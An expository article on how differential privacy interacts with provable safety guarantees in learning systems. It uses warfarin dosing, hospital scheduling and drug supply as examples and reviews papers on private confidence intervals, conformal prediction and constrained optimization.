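# Privacy Protection and Provable Safety in Systems That Learn from Users

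## What privacy guarantees and safety guarantees promise

Many systems learn from the people who use them. An app that suggests drug doses, for example, can improve its suggestions as patients report how they responded. The designers of such a system can give users two kinds of mathematical guarantee. A privacy guarantee limits how much anyone can work out about one user from what the system does. A safety guarantee is a proof that the system will stay within some limit, such as a maximum dose, either always or with a stated probability. The two interfere with each other. Privacy methods usually add random noise, which makes it harder to prove that a limit holds. Safety limits are often based on users' data and can reveal some of it.

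Warfarin, a widely prescribed drug against blood clots, is a well-studied case. The right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Genes explain part of the difference, so researchers have fitted dosing models to earlier patients' records, including genetic markers. The makers of an app that uses such a model must keep every patient's markers secret and give every patient a safe dose.

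Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether a dosing model could be both private and safe. They fitted the model to data from 2,644 patients. They could then guess a patient's genetic marker up to 22% more accurately than from the marker's frequency alone, if they knew the model, the patient's stable dose and some background facts. They refitted the model with differential privacy, which gives more privacy at smaller values of a setting called ε. The attack failed at ε of 1 or below. But in simulated 90-day trials, ε of 5 or below raised the risk of stroke, bleeding and death, in the worst case to 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed starting dose. The risk rose even though the simulation enforced a safety limit of 15 mg a day on every dose. The study used the privacy methods of 2014, and better ones might do less harm.

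### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a requirement that an algorithm can meet or fail to meet. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one person's data. (Some authors let neighbours differ by the exchange of one person for another, as in the examples below, and others by one person's presence or absence.) The book chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the standard definition. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

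Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, so few people regard 5 as strong protection. The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, and in pure DP, δ = 0. The inequality holds regardless of the attacker's prior knowledge or computing power.

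Differential privacy (DP) limits only the extra harm from taking part in a dataset, so it does not cover everything that people call privacy. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurer may raise the premium, but it would have done so even if that smoker had stayed out of the study. In the warfarin result, the attack worked nearly as well on patients outside the training data as on those inside it (the difference was 4% in accuracy), so most of the leak was general knowledge about how genes relate to doses, which DP does not promise to hide. The private models probably hid it at low ε because the noise had blurred the relation between genes and doses, and that blurring also makes a model dose badly.

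Randomness is necessary because exact statistics that look harmless separately can reveal a person's data when combined. Suppose a firm with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires one more person and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can now calculate that the new employee earns $630,000. Adding random noise to both averages would have made that calculation unreliable.

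The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the computed quantity. A count has sensitivity 1. The average daily dose of n patients has sensitivity 15/n mg if every dose is between 0 and 15 mg. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale b = sensitivity/ε. One person's data can shift the centre of the output's distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure DP requires.

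The noise exceeds t in magnitude with probability e^(−t/b). At ε = 0.5 with 10,000 patients, the noisy average dose is within about 0.009 mg of the true average 95% of the time. With 50 patients, the margin is 1.8 mg, which a doctor would notice. An error of any size is possible unless the designer truncates the noise.

The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise instead. It measures sensitivity as the largest straight-line (ℓ2) distance that one person can move a list of numbers, while the Laplace mechanism adds up the sizes of the changes to each number. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · sensitivity/ε is enough for (ε, δ)-DP. With δ at one in a million, this is 5.3 times sensitivity/ε, compared with 1.4 times for Laplace noise, so the Gaussian mechanism needs more noise for a single number. It is better suited to long lists. If one person can change every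 number equally, it needs less noise than the Laplace mechanism at this δ when the list has 15 or more numbers.

Learning systems release outputs repeatedly, and the privacy losses add up. If one output satisfies pure DP with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the probability ratios multiply. This property is called composition. An app that refits its model on the same patients every day for 90 days, with ε = 0.1 each time, ends with a total ε of 9, which allows a probability ratio of up to about 8,100. To keep the total at 1 by simple addition, each refit would need 90 times the noise of a single release at ε = 1. Finer accounting can lower the total, but the privacy loss still grows with repeated use.

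By contrast, post-processing, meaning any calculation on a private output that does not go back to the data, keeps the same guarantee. This covers some safety measures. For example, an app can compute a noisy dose and cap it at 15 mg without further loss of privacy, provided the designers chose 15 mg without looking at the patients' data. If the app instead learns the cap from patients' reactions, the cap is itself an output of the private data and needs its own share of ε.

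Under pure DP, changing one person's data multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so changing the data of k people multiplies it by at most e^(kε). This property, called group privacy, makes it harder to detect harm that affects only a few people. Suppose an app raises an alarm about a harmless drug 1% of the time, and ε = 0.5. If three patients have severe reactions and nothing else in the data differs, the probability of an alarm is at most 4.5%. A 90% chance of an alarm requires at least nine such patients. No algorithm can avoid this limit, because it follows from the definition of pure DP. The same bound improves safety when k people send in false reports, because it limits how much they can change the probability of an output.

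### Who sees the raw data, and what counts as one person's data

Central and local DP differ in who adds the noise. In central DP, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to whatever it releases. In local DP, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains, users add noise on their phones or laptops before sending anything, so the guarantee holds even if the operator is hostile.

The oldest local method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. People with the sensitive trait say yes three quarters of the time, and people without it say yes one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that a respondent has the trait,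 but the analyst can still estimate how common the trait is.

Randomized response, which adds noise locally, is less accurate than central Laplace noise at the same ε. Suppose 10,000 patients report whether they had a side effect, and ε = 0.5. With central Laplace noise, the privacy error in the reported share stays below about 0.06 percentage points 95% of the time. With randomized response, that bound is about four percentage points. The ratio between the two errors grows with more users, because the central error shrinks as 1/n and the local error only as 1/√n.

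Neither definition quite suits an app that gives each patient a personal dose. If the whole list of doses had to satisfy central DP, no patient's dose could depend much on that patient's own genes, so the doses would be of little use. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced joint DP to deal with the same problem for a mediator that advises each player in a game. Joint DP requires that, for each person, the outputs sent to everyone else, taken together, be differentially private in that person's data.

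*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the definition to systems that serve users one after another. Changing one user's data can change the probability of anything the other users see, including the system's final policy, by a factor of at most e^ε, even if all the other users collude. A user who returns gets the weaker protection of group privacy.

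Under joint DP, the operator still sees everything, so the patient has to trust the operator. Joint DP also doesn't limit what a patient's own dose reveals to someone who learns it, such as a pharmacist, an employer, or the attacker in the warfarin study, who knew the patient's dose.

The meaning of ε also depends on whether the guarantee covers a single record or everything that one user contributed. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) formally defines both versions. Under record-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ by one record. Under user-level DP, they may differ in any or all of one user's records. User-level DP is stronger, and *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that it implies record-level DP at the same ε. For a patient with ninety blood tests on file, record-level DP hides the result of any one test, but it may well reveal that the patient is on warfarin. OpenDP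 gives an example with taxi data, where one person may take up to ten trips. Protecting single trips instead of people needs only a tenth of the noise for the same stated ε.

Designers can convert a record-level guarantee into a user-level one. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) describes the usual method of keeping at most k records per user and applying group privacy. Record-level ε then becomes user-level kε, while δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1 and k = 10, a δ of one in a million becomes more than one in a hundred, which is no longer negligible. A value of ε is therefore hard to judge on its own. The US standards institute NIST says vendors may claim that their software makes re-identification impossible, and it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues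 (2025) to help organizations assess such claims.

### Three strengths of safety guarantee

Safety guarantees vary as much as privacy guarantees do. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write a safety constraint as c ≤ 0. For a dose limit of 15 mg, for example, c would be the dose minus 15 mg. They grade each guarantee by how strictly it ensures that the constraint is met.

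The strongest kind of safety guarantee is a limit that the system never crosses, meaning c ≤ 0 at every step. A weaker kind is a limit that holds with high probability, Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, where p may apply to each step or to the whole period. If a dose stays within its limit with probability 0.99 on each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one overdose in 90 days is about 60%. The weakest kind limits only an average, such as the expected number of overdose days per patient. An average of one overdose day per patient over 90 days would allow one patient in 90 to get an overdose every day if the others had none.

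The right kind of safety guarantee depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a car crash, and soft limits where the system can recover. Hard limits need accurate models and make the system cautious. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods with soft constraints need no explicit model, since the system learns about safety from experience. Methods with probabilistic guarantees start from a probabilistic model or build one from sampled data, which an app that learns from patients would have to collect from them.

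Every safety certificate, a proved statement that a system respects a limit, depends on a model of the world. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. A guarantee that a patient's warfarin dose stays within a 15 mg cap assumes little more than that the patient takes what the app prescribes. A guarantee that the patient's blood will clot at a healthy rate also assumes a model of how the body handles warfarin, and if that model is wrong for the patient, the proof doesn't apply to them.

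Azize and Basu (2023) argue in *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* that a definition of privacy for a learning system should depend only on the system's rule for choosing actions, not on assumptions about the environment. The noise added for differential privacy therefore has to protect patients in every possible dataset, including ones no hospital will ever see. A safety proof has to hold with that noise, but only in the environment where the system runs.

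When a system needs both guarantees, the noise added for privacy makes safety harder to prove. A system that learns from data usually proves an action safe with a confidence set, which contains the values of an unknown quantity that remain plausible given the data. It checks that the action respects the limit for every value in the set. To account for privacy noise, the set has to include more values. The system can then no longer prove that some safe doses are safe, and the patients who need those doses go without.

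The other question is what a safety mechanism reveals about the people whose data shaped it. Its outputs can expose private information even when the data stays secret. *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (Azize and Basu, 2022) shows this with a recommendation service, where the recommendations change in response to a user's clicks and can expose what the user likes even if nobody sees the clicks. A dose limit can expose a patient in the same way. Suppose an app lowers its cap for everyone from 12 mg to 9 mg the day after one patient bleeds. Anyone who sees the new cap and knows who was in the clinic can guess what happened, even though nobody has published that patient's record.

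## How privacy noise widens a statistical test of safety

The simplest safety certificate for a system already in use is an upper confidence bound on its failure rate. Suppose 2,000 patients have tried a dosing app and 20 of them, or 1%, received a dangerous dose. A hospital will keep the app only if it can show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate among all such patients is below 5%. Privacy noise raises the bound by an amount that depends mostly on who adds the noise.

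### The margin with and without privacy

Write p for the true failure rate and p̂ for the rate observed among n independent patients. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample looks much better than the truth:

Pr(p ≥ p̂ + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted error probability α and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With 2,000 patients and α = 0.05, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 3.7%, and the app passes.

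If the hospital uses central DP with ε = 1 and adds Laplace noise to the count of failures, the noise in the rate has scale 1/(nε). The bound can now be wrong because the sample contained unusually few failures or because the noise lowered the estimate. If we allow each a probability of 2.5%, the sampling margin grows to √(ln 40/(2n)), or 3.0 points. The noise falls below −t with probability ½e^(−tnε), so its margin is ln(20)/(nε), or 0.15 points. If the noisy estimate is again 1%, the bound is 4.2% and the app still passes. Two thirds of the increase comes from splitting the error probability and one third from the noise itself. Allowing the noise a tenth of the error probability would lower the bound to 4.0%.

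Under local DP, each patient's phone uses a form of randomized response that reports the true outcome with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite outcome otherwise. At ε = 1, these probabilities are 73% and 27%. Most of the reported failures are then false. The analyst subtracts 27%, the expected share of false reports, from the reported failure rate and divides the result by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities. This division also multiplies the sampling error by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or 2.16. The margin becomes 5.9 points and the bound 6.9%, so the app fails the safety test.

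| | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality | Bound from exact binomial probabilities | Patients needed to pass (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 3.7% | 1.45% | 940 |
| Central DP, ε = 1 | 4.2% | 1.66% | 1,300 |
| Local DP, ε = 1 | 6.9% | 4.6% | 4,400 |

The test fails under local DP partly because of the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where sample proportions vary most. An exact binomial calculation accounts for the smaller variation of rare events, and with it even the local version passes, at 4.6%. But it also increases the ratio of the local bound to the non-private one, to about three. This is because randomized answers cause about 27% of phones to report a failure, and a share near 27% varies much more from sample to sample than a share near 1%.

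### Small groups and strict privacy

The central noise margin shrinks as 1/n and the sampling margin only as 1/√n, so noise matters most in small samples. With the error probability split equally, the two margins are the same size when

ε√n = ln 20/√(ln(40)/2) ≈ 2.2.

For the 2,000 patients at ε = 1, ε√n is 45, and the noise hardly matters. At ε = 0.1, the noise equals the sampling error in a group of about 490 patients and exceeds it in any smaller group. Among 100 carriers of a rare genetic variant, for example, the sampling margin is 14 points and the noise adds another 30, so the hospital could not certify the app for these patients even if none of them had been harmed.

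Repeated testing also widens the noise margin, because privacy losses add up. If the hospital divides a total ε of 1 equally among 90 daily bounds, the noise margin for all 2,000 patients is 13 points instead of 0.15. Systems that update their confidence sets while they choose actions have this problem at every step.

The multiplier of 2.16 for local DP does not depend on n, so a local test at ε = 1 always needs 4.7 times as many patients as a test without privacy. At ε = 0.1, it needs 400 times as many.

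### What happens if the analyst ignores the noise

If an analyst corrects the estimate for false reports but keeps the non-private test's margin of 2.7 points, the bound's stated confidence will be too high. In the local example, an app with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 11% of the time, although the test is supposed to pass such an app at most 5% of the time.

Wang, Kifer and Lee (2018) pointed out in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization* that an uncertainty estimate has to count both sampling noise and privacy noise. They also addressed the privacy risk from an interval's width, which usually depends on how much the data vary and so can reveal something about individuals. Their method, which covers models such as logistic regression, therefore divides the privacy budget between fitting the model and estimating its uncertainty.

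Later work applies the same idea to drug safety. The quantity of interest there is usually the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received a treatment and if nobody did. Hospital records make this hard to estimate, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients. Schröder, Hartenstein and Feuerriegel (2025), in *PRIVATE*, start from a standard estimator that uses two models, one for the outcome and one for the chance of receiving the treatment. The estimate converges to the right answer if either model is correct. Their method then has three steps:

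1. Add Gaussian noise to the estimated effect, scaled to the most that one patient could influence it.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the estimated variance, and replace any negative result with zero.
3. Compute the interval from the sum of the sampling variance and the variance of the noise added in the first step.

The third step makes a large difference. Schröder and colleagues simulated data with a known treatment effect 500 times at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Nominal 95% intervals that left out the privacy noise contained the true effect in only 1% to 4% of runs, while the PRIVATE intervals contained it in 95% to 96%. Such low coverage implies that the privacy noise was at least 40 times as large as the sampling error, so it mattered far more in these simulations than in the example of the 2,000 patients.

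The correct intervals can be too wide to use. Schröder and colleagues also analysed the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients to see whether a heart catheter changed the probability of death. At ε = 0.5, the 95% interval for the change ran from −39 to +48 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, it ran from −187 to +237 points, which is wider than the range of possible effects. All the private intervals in the paper include zero, so a hospital could not tell from them whether the catheter helps or harms. Schröder and colleagues call the intervals informative, which is hard to accept for a safety decision.

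PRIVATE's privacy protection is also in some doubt. It adds no noise to the two underlying models because it assumes that one patient barely changes them, though it offers private training of those models as an alternative. Lebeda, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference*, object that without strong assumptions a single record can change a fitted model arbitrarily. They divide the patients into K groups and train separate models on each group. They then average each patient's predictions over the K − 1 models not trained on that patient's record. One record can affect only one model, so its effect on any other patient's average is of order 1/K. They can therefore use any kind of model and still bound the noise they need, but each model is trained on less data.

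### Private prediction sets

A treatment-effect interval describes an average, but a doctor often needs a guarantee about the next patient. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing a single prediction with a set of plausible answers. For a chest X-ray, the set might contain "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" but not "normal". The method guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however bad the underlying model is, although a bad model produces larger sets.

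The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them for calibration. Each calibration example gets a score for how badly the model did on it, for instance one minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning the order in which they arrived carries no information, then the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so it falls at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time.

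That guarantee is an average over patients. A method could reach 90% by covering only 50% of a group that makes up one ninth of patients and 95% of the rest.

The cutoff is also a privacy risk, because it is one patient's score. Training the model privately does not protect the calibration patients, since they were not in the training data. *Private Prediction Sets* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by choosing the cutoff at random from a grid of values, with probabilities that fall exponentially as values get further from the desired rank. A random cutoff may be too low, so the method aims for a higher rank. With 1,000 calibration patients, a grid of 1,000 values and ε = 1, the target moves from about the 90th percentile of the scores to the 93rd. At ε = 0.1, the required percentile exceeds 100, so the method aims for the largest score and the prediction sets include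 nearly everything.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that coverage exceeds the target by at most an amount of order 1/(nε), ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/n without privacy. In their image-recognition experiments, private calibration made the prediction sets only slightly larger. Private training had a larger effect. At ε = 8 it reduced the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%, and a less accurate model needs larger prediction sets. They concluded that the loss from privacy comes mainly from training. That holds for moderate ε and for calibration sets of 1,000 to 30,000 images, the range they used. With few patients and strict privacy, private calibration can become useless even without private training.

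Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, tried to avoid the overly large sets. Their method, P-COQS, finds the cutoff by repeatedly halving an interval and asking for a noisy count of the scores below the midpoint. It does not aim higher to compensate for the noise. On a simulated problem with two classes, 2,400 calibration examples and a 90% target, they reported these averages over 1,000 runs:

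| Stated ε | Coverage, 2021 method | Set size, 2021 method | Coverage, P-COQS | Set size, P-COQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 2.00 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.40 |

At ε = 0.1, the 2021 method nearly always returned both classes, which gives a doctor no information. P-COQS looks much better, but the first row of the table is much too favourable to it because the two methods did not provide the same level of privacy. P-COQS satisfies zero-concentrated DP, a variant suited to Gaussian noise, with its own parameter ρ. Romanus and Molinari treated ρ = 0.1 as equivalent to pure DP with ε = 0.1. Under Wang and colleagues' conversion rules, pure DP at ε = 0.1 implies ρ = 0.005, so P-COQS used noise about 4.5 times smaller than a matched comparison would require. Conversely, ρ = 0.1 guarantees only ε of about 2.2 with δ = 0.00001.

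P-COQS also gives up the strict guarantee, so its coverage can fall short of the target by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of calibration examples. With 100 examples, 24 of them for calibration, its average coverage was 85% at the stated ε of 1, compared with 98% for the 2021 method. For a safety certificate, sets that are too large are usually better than sets that leave out the true answer too often.

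Another way to get smaller prediction sets is to train and calibrate on the same records instead of setting some aside. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Reusing records normally breaks the guarantee, because a model fits its own training data better than new data. But a privately trained model cannot depend much on any one record, so it fits a new patient almost as well as one in the training data. To cover the remaining difference, the paper replaces the permitted miss rate α with e^(−ε₁)(α − δ), where ε₁ is the privacy parameter of the training step. Stricter privacy (smaller ε₁) requires a smaller correction. For a 10% miss rate and negligible δ, the corrected rate is 9.5% at ε₁ = 0.05 and 3.7% at ε₁ = 1.

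Wu and colleagues then choose the cutoff privately, with a further correction of 2/(nε) for the share of ε used in that step. At a total ε of 0.1, their intervals were shorter than those of the 2021 method on simulated and real data. On the smaller datasets, the 2021 method's cutoff was almost always the largest score. Their proof is weaker, though, because it needs two extra assumptions about the random cutoff and the distribution of new scores to show that the fully private method reaches its target coverage. They leave finding conditions that a user could check to future work.

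### How privacy can keep a safety test honest

Wu and colleagues' method depends on private training being insensitive to any single record. The same property can protect a safety test from the common mistake of testing many options on the same data and reporting the one that looks best. Suppose a company has 2,949 versions of an app, all with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and tests each at an error probability of 5%. We would expect as many as 147 to pass by luck. The bound on the best-looking version's failure rate would then be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

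One standard remedy is to choose a version on half of the data and test it on the other half, which wastes data. The other, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error probability by the number of versions. For 2,000 patients and 2,949 versions, this widens the Hoeffding margin from 2.7 to 5.2 percentage points, so a version with an observed failure rate of 1% would no longer pass a 5% limit.

Differential privacy offers a third remedy. If no single record has much influence on which version wins, then the choice can't follow the accidents of the sample very closely. Suppose the selection step satisfies pure DP with parameter ε. The selected version's bound keeps its overall error probability α if the analyst computes it at the stricter level

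α′ = (α − β) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)),

where β is any number between 0 and α. The number of versions does not appear in this formula. But ε has to be tiny, of order 1/√n, or α′ becomes uselessly small. For 2,000 patients at ε = 1, the exponential factor is below e^(−1000). A selection step with the usual privacy settings therefore gets no protection from this formula.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use the idea to choose policies, here rules for deciding who receives a text message from a large technology company. They wanted to raise user retention without increasing messaging costs by more than 50%. SNPL first computes a confidence bound on the margin by which each candidate meets the constraints. It adds Laplace noise to that bound, compares it with a noisy threshold, and stops once it has kept a fixed number of candidates. It then computes bounds only for those candidates,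 at the level α′, and picks the one with the highest estimated retention among those that pass. If none passes, the company keeps its existing policy.

SNPL was tested on 2,949 candidate policies by resampling about 13,000 records from a randomized experiment. Setting ε to 0.1/√n, or about 0.0009 for 12,000 records, lowers α only from 10% to about 8%. At that sample size, using bounds valid for any n, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, while data splitting and the Bonferroni correction found one in at most 34%. SNPL's expected gain in retention was 150% higher than that of the best alternative, and it never returned a policy that broke the constraints.

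It is less clear how much of this gain came from differential privacy. By the paper's formulas, the noise at these settings has a scale of at least 1.5 on the threshold and twice that on each candidate, while all outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Noise that large would make the first step close to a random draw. A random draw can still work well if most candidates are good, and the company had already used the rest of its 1.2 million records to build promising ones. SNPL would then gain mainly because it has to correct for a few candidates instead of 2,949. But a plain random draw would have the same advantage and wouldn't need the correction to α′.

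The paper's simulations with a stronger signal fit this explanation. In those simulations, SNPL found an acceptable policy in only 19% to 23% of runs, compared with 54% to 63% for the Bonferroni correction. Cho and colleagues present SNPL as a method for large sets of policies and weak signals, and plan to look for better settings. A comparison with randomly drawn candidates would show whether the private selection step helps.

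SNPL also does not protect users' privacy, because only its first step is differentially private and its final choice uses exact estimates from everyone's records. To protect them, a company would have to add noise to the final choice and to any bounds it published, and then widen those bounds to account for the noise.

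## Safety limits computed from private data

A statistical test of safety accepts a small chance of being wrong, and a wider margin can compensate for the noise added to protect privacy. But some limits must never be exceeded. A hospital cannot perform more procedures than its staff can carry out, and a pharmacy cannot ship drugs it doesn't have. If such a limit depends on private data, the system has to stay within it every time and keep it secret.

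### How the best decision reveals its limit

Suppose a hospital can perform one procedure a day for each staff member who is fit for duty, and it publishes its schedule. If all 60 staff members are fit, the best schedule has 60 procedures. If tomorrow's schedule has 59, anyone who knows that 59 of them are fit can conclude that the 60th is ill.

The same thing happens in linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. If such a program with non-negative variables has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the safe set, where several limits hold exactly. Publishing that solution usually reveals those limits.

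Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations*, illustrate the problem with a hospital that orders a drug for its branches. Branch j needs r_j units because it has that many patients with a certain disease. Pharmacy i has q_i units in stock, and shipping one unit from pharmacy i to branch j costs c_ij. The hospital chooses shipments x_ij ≥ 0 to minimize

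Σ c_ij x_ij, subject to Σ_j x_ij ≤ q_i for each pharmacy and Σ_i x_ij ≥ r_j for each branch.

If every shipment costs something, the cheapest plan sends each branch exactly as much of the drug as it needs. A driver who adds up the deliveries to a branch then knows how many of its patients have the disease. Adding ordinary Laplace noise to the branches' needs would hide this number, but it could leave a branch short of the drug.

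### Why pure DP and hard limits conflict

Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and let V be the set of actions that are unsafe under D′. A method M that never breaks a limit chooses from V with probability zero when the data are D′. Differential privacy then restricts what M can do when the data are D:

Pr(M(D) ∈ V) ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

This holds even if every action in V is safe under D. For example, 60 procedures are safe when 60 staff are fit, but would be unsafe if one staff member fell ill. A hospital with δ = 10⁻⁶ can therefore schedule 60 procedures with probability at most one in a million.

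Under pure DP, δ is zero, so M can never choose an action that would be unsafe under a neighbouring dataset. Muñoz Medina and colleagues extend this argument to all datasets. A chain of neighbours connects any two datasets, and neighbours must have the same set of possible outputs, so M can choose only actions that are safe under every possible dataset. The best it can do is ignore the data and always take the best of those actions. If no action is safe under every dataset, no pure DP method can respect the limits.

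In the scheduling example, everyone could be ill at once, so pure DP allows only an empty schedule. A dose cap that doctors choose without looking at patients' data is also a data-blind limit, but it is more useful because doctors already know a range of doses that is both safe and effective.

A positive δ doesn't always help. If neighbouring datasets D and D′ have no safe action in common, every action M takes under D is unsafe under D′. The inequality then gives 1 ≤ δ, which means no privacy.

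When the limit changes gradually, the inequality shows how far below it the system has to stay. Let n be the number of staff who are fit, and let p_k be the highest probability, over all values of n, of scheduling one of the top k safe numbers, from n − k + 1 to n. We already know that p_1 ≤ δ. Now compare the top k + 1 numbers for n staff with the situation where n − 1 are fit. One of those numbers, n itself, is unsafe there, and the others are the top k numbers for n − 1 staff. So p_(k+1) ≤ e^ε p_k + δ, and repeating this step gives

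p_k ≤ δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The factor after δ is the same one by which δ grows in group privacy. The bound reaches 1 at

k = (1/ε) ln((e^ε − 1)/δ + 1).

A method that always stays within fewer than k procedures of the limit would violate the inequality. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, k is 14.4. Summing the bounds on p_k shows that any private method that never exceeds the limit must schedule an average of at least 12.9 fewer procedures than the staff could perform. At ε = 0.1, k is 116, which is more than the 60 procedures available. The probability of scheduling even one procedure is then at most 0.4%.

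### Moving the limit inwards

Muñoz Medina and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this bound. It applies to any problem of the form "maximize g(x) subject to Ax ≤ b(D)", where the matrix A is public and the m limits in b(D) depend on private data. The sensitivity Δ is the most that one person can change the limits, added up over all of them. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the shift s = (Δ/ε) ln(m(e^ε − 1)/δ + 1).
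2. For each limit, draw noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, cut off at −s and s.
3. Subtract s from the limit and add the noise. If the result is lower than the limit could be under any dataset, use that lowest possible value instead.
4. Solve the problem with the new limits.

The noise never exceeds s, so each new limit lies between b − 2s and b, apart from the adjustment in step 3. The solution is therefore always safe under the true limits. Step 4 uses only the noisy limits, so it is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

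The privacy proof divides the possible noisy limits into those that can occur under both of two neighbouring datasets and those that can occur under only one. For the first group, the Laplace distribution keeps the ratio of probabilities below e^ε. An example from the second group is a noisy hospital limit of 59.5, which is possible only if at least 60 people are fit, so someone who knows about the other 59 learns the health of the last one. The formula for s makes the total probability of the second group at most δ.

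With one limit and Δ = 1, s equals the k in the impossibility argument. The table shows s at δ = 10⁻⁶ and what a hospital with 60 fit staff and one with 6,000 each lose because of it.

| ε | Shift s | Average noisy limit, 60 staff | Average loss, 6,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 | almost 0 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 33 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 14 | 46 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8 | 52 | 0.1% |

At ε = 1, the method loses 14.4 procedures on average before rounding, and no method can lose fewer than 12.9. The two requirements themselves therefore cause the small hospital's problem at ε = 0.1, and better noise would not solve it.

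The shift depends on how much one person can change the limits, not on their size, so it has little effect on the large hospital. The shift grows when one person affects several limits. If a nurse counts towards the limits of five wards, Δ is 5, and each ward's shift at ε = 1 is 80. Publishing repeatedly has a similar effect. If a hospital wants a total ε of 1 and a total δ of 10⁻⁶ for seven daily schedules, and divides both equally, it needs a daily shift of 97. With 60 staff, it could schedule almost nothing all week.

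For problems with many variables, the loss also depends on the objective and on the shape of the safe set. Let L be the most that g can change per unit change in x, and let α(A) measure how far the safe set can move when the limits change by one unit. Muñoz Medina and colleagues proved that their method always satisfies

loss ≤ (2LΔ/ε) · α(A) · ln(m(e^ε − 1)/δ + 1).

They also constructed problems with L = 1 in which every (ε, δ)-DP method that never breaks a limit has

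expected loss ≥ (Δ/4ε) · α(A) · ln((e^ε − 1)/(2δ) + 1).

The two bounds match up to a constant and a factor of order ln m. For the schedule at ε = 1, the upper bound is 28.7 procedures and the lower bound is 3.4, so the direct calculation is more precise. The lower bound covers problems in which each limit applies to a single variable and always binds. The loss from privacy can be much smaller when the best solution doesn't reach the private limit.

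### The need for an action that is always safe

The method assumes that at least one action is safe under every possible dataset. An empty schedule meets this condition, but in the drug-supply problem doing nothing is unsafe because the patients need the drug. A plan that is safe under every dataset has to send each branch the most it could need. If there are 1,000 patients and any of them could be at any of ten branches, the branches must stock 10,000 units in total, even though the patients need at most 1,000.

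Protecting privacy also means sending branches more of the drug than they need on an ordinary day. Suppose adding or removing one patient changes one branch's need by one unit. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each of the ten branches then receives about 17 surplus units on average, or 167 in total. A hospital may accept this for a cheap drug, but probably not for one in short supply.

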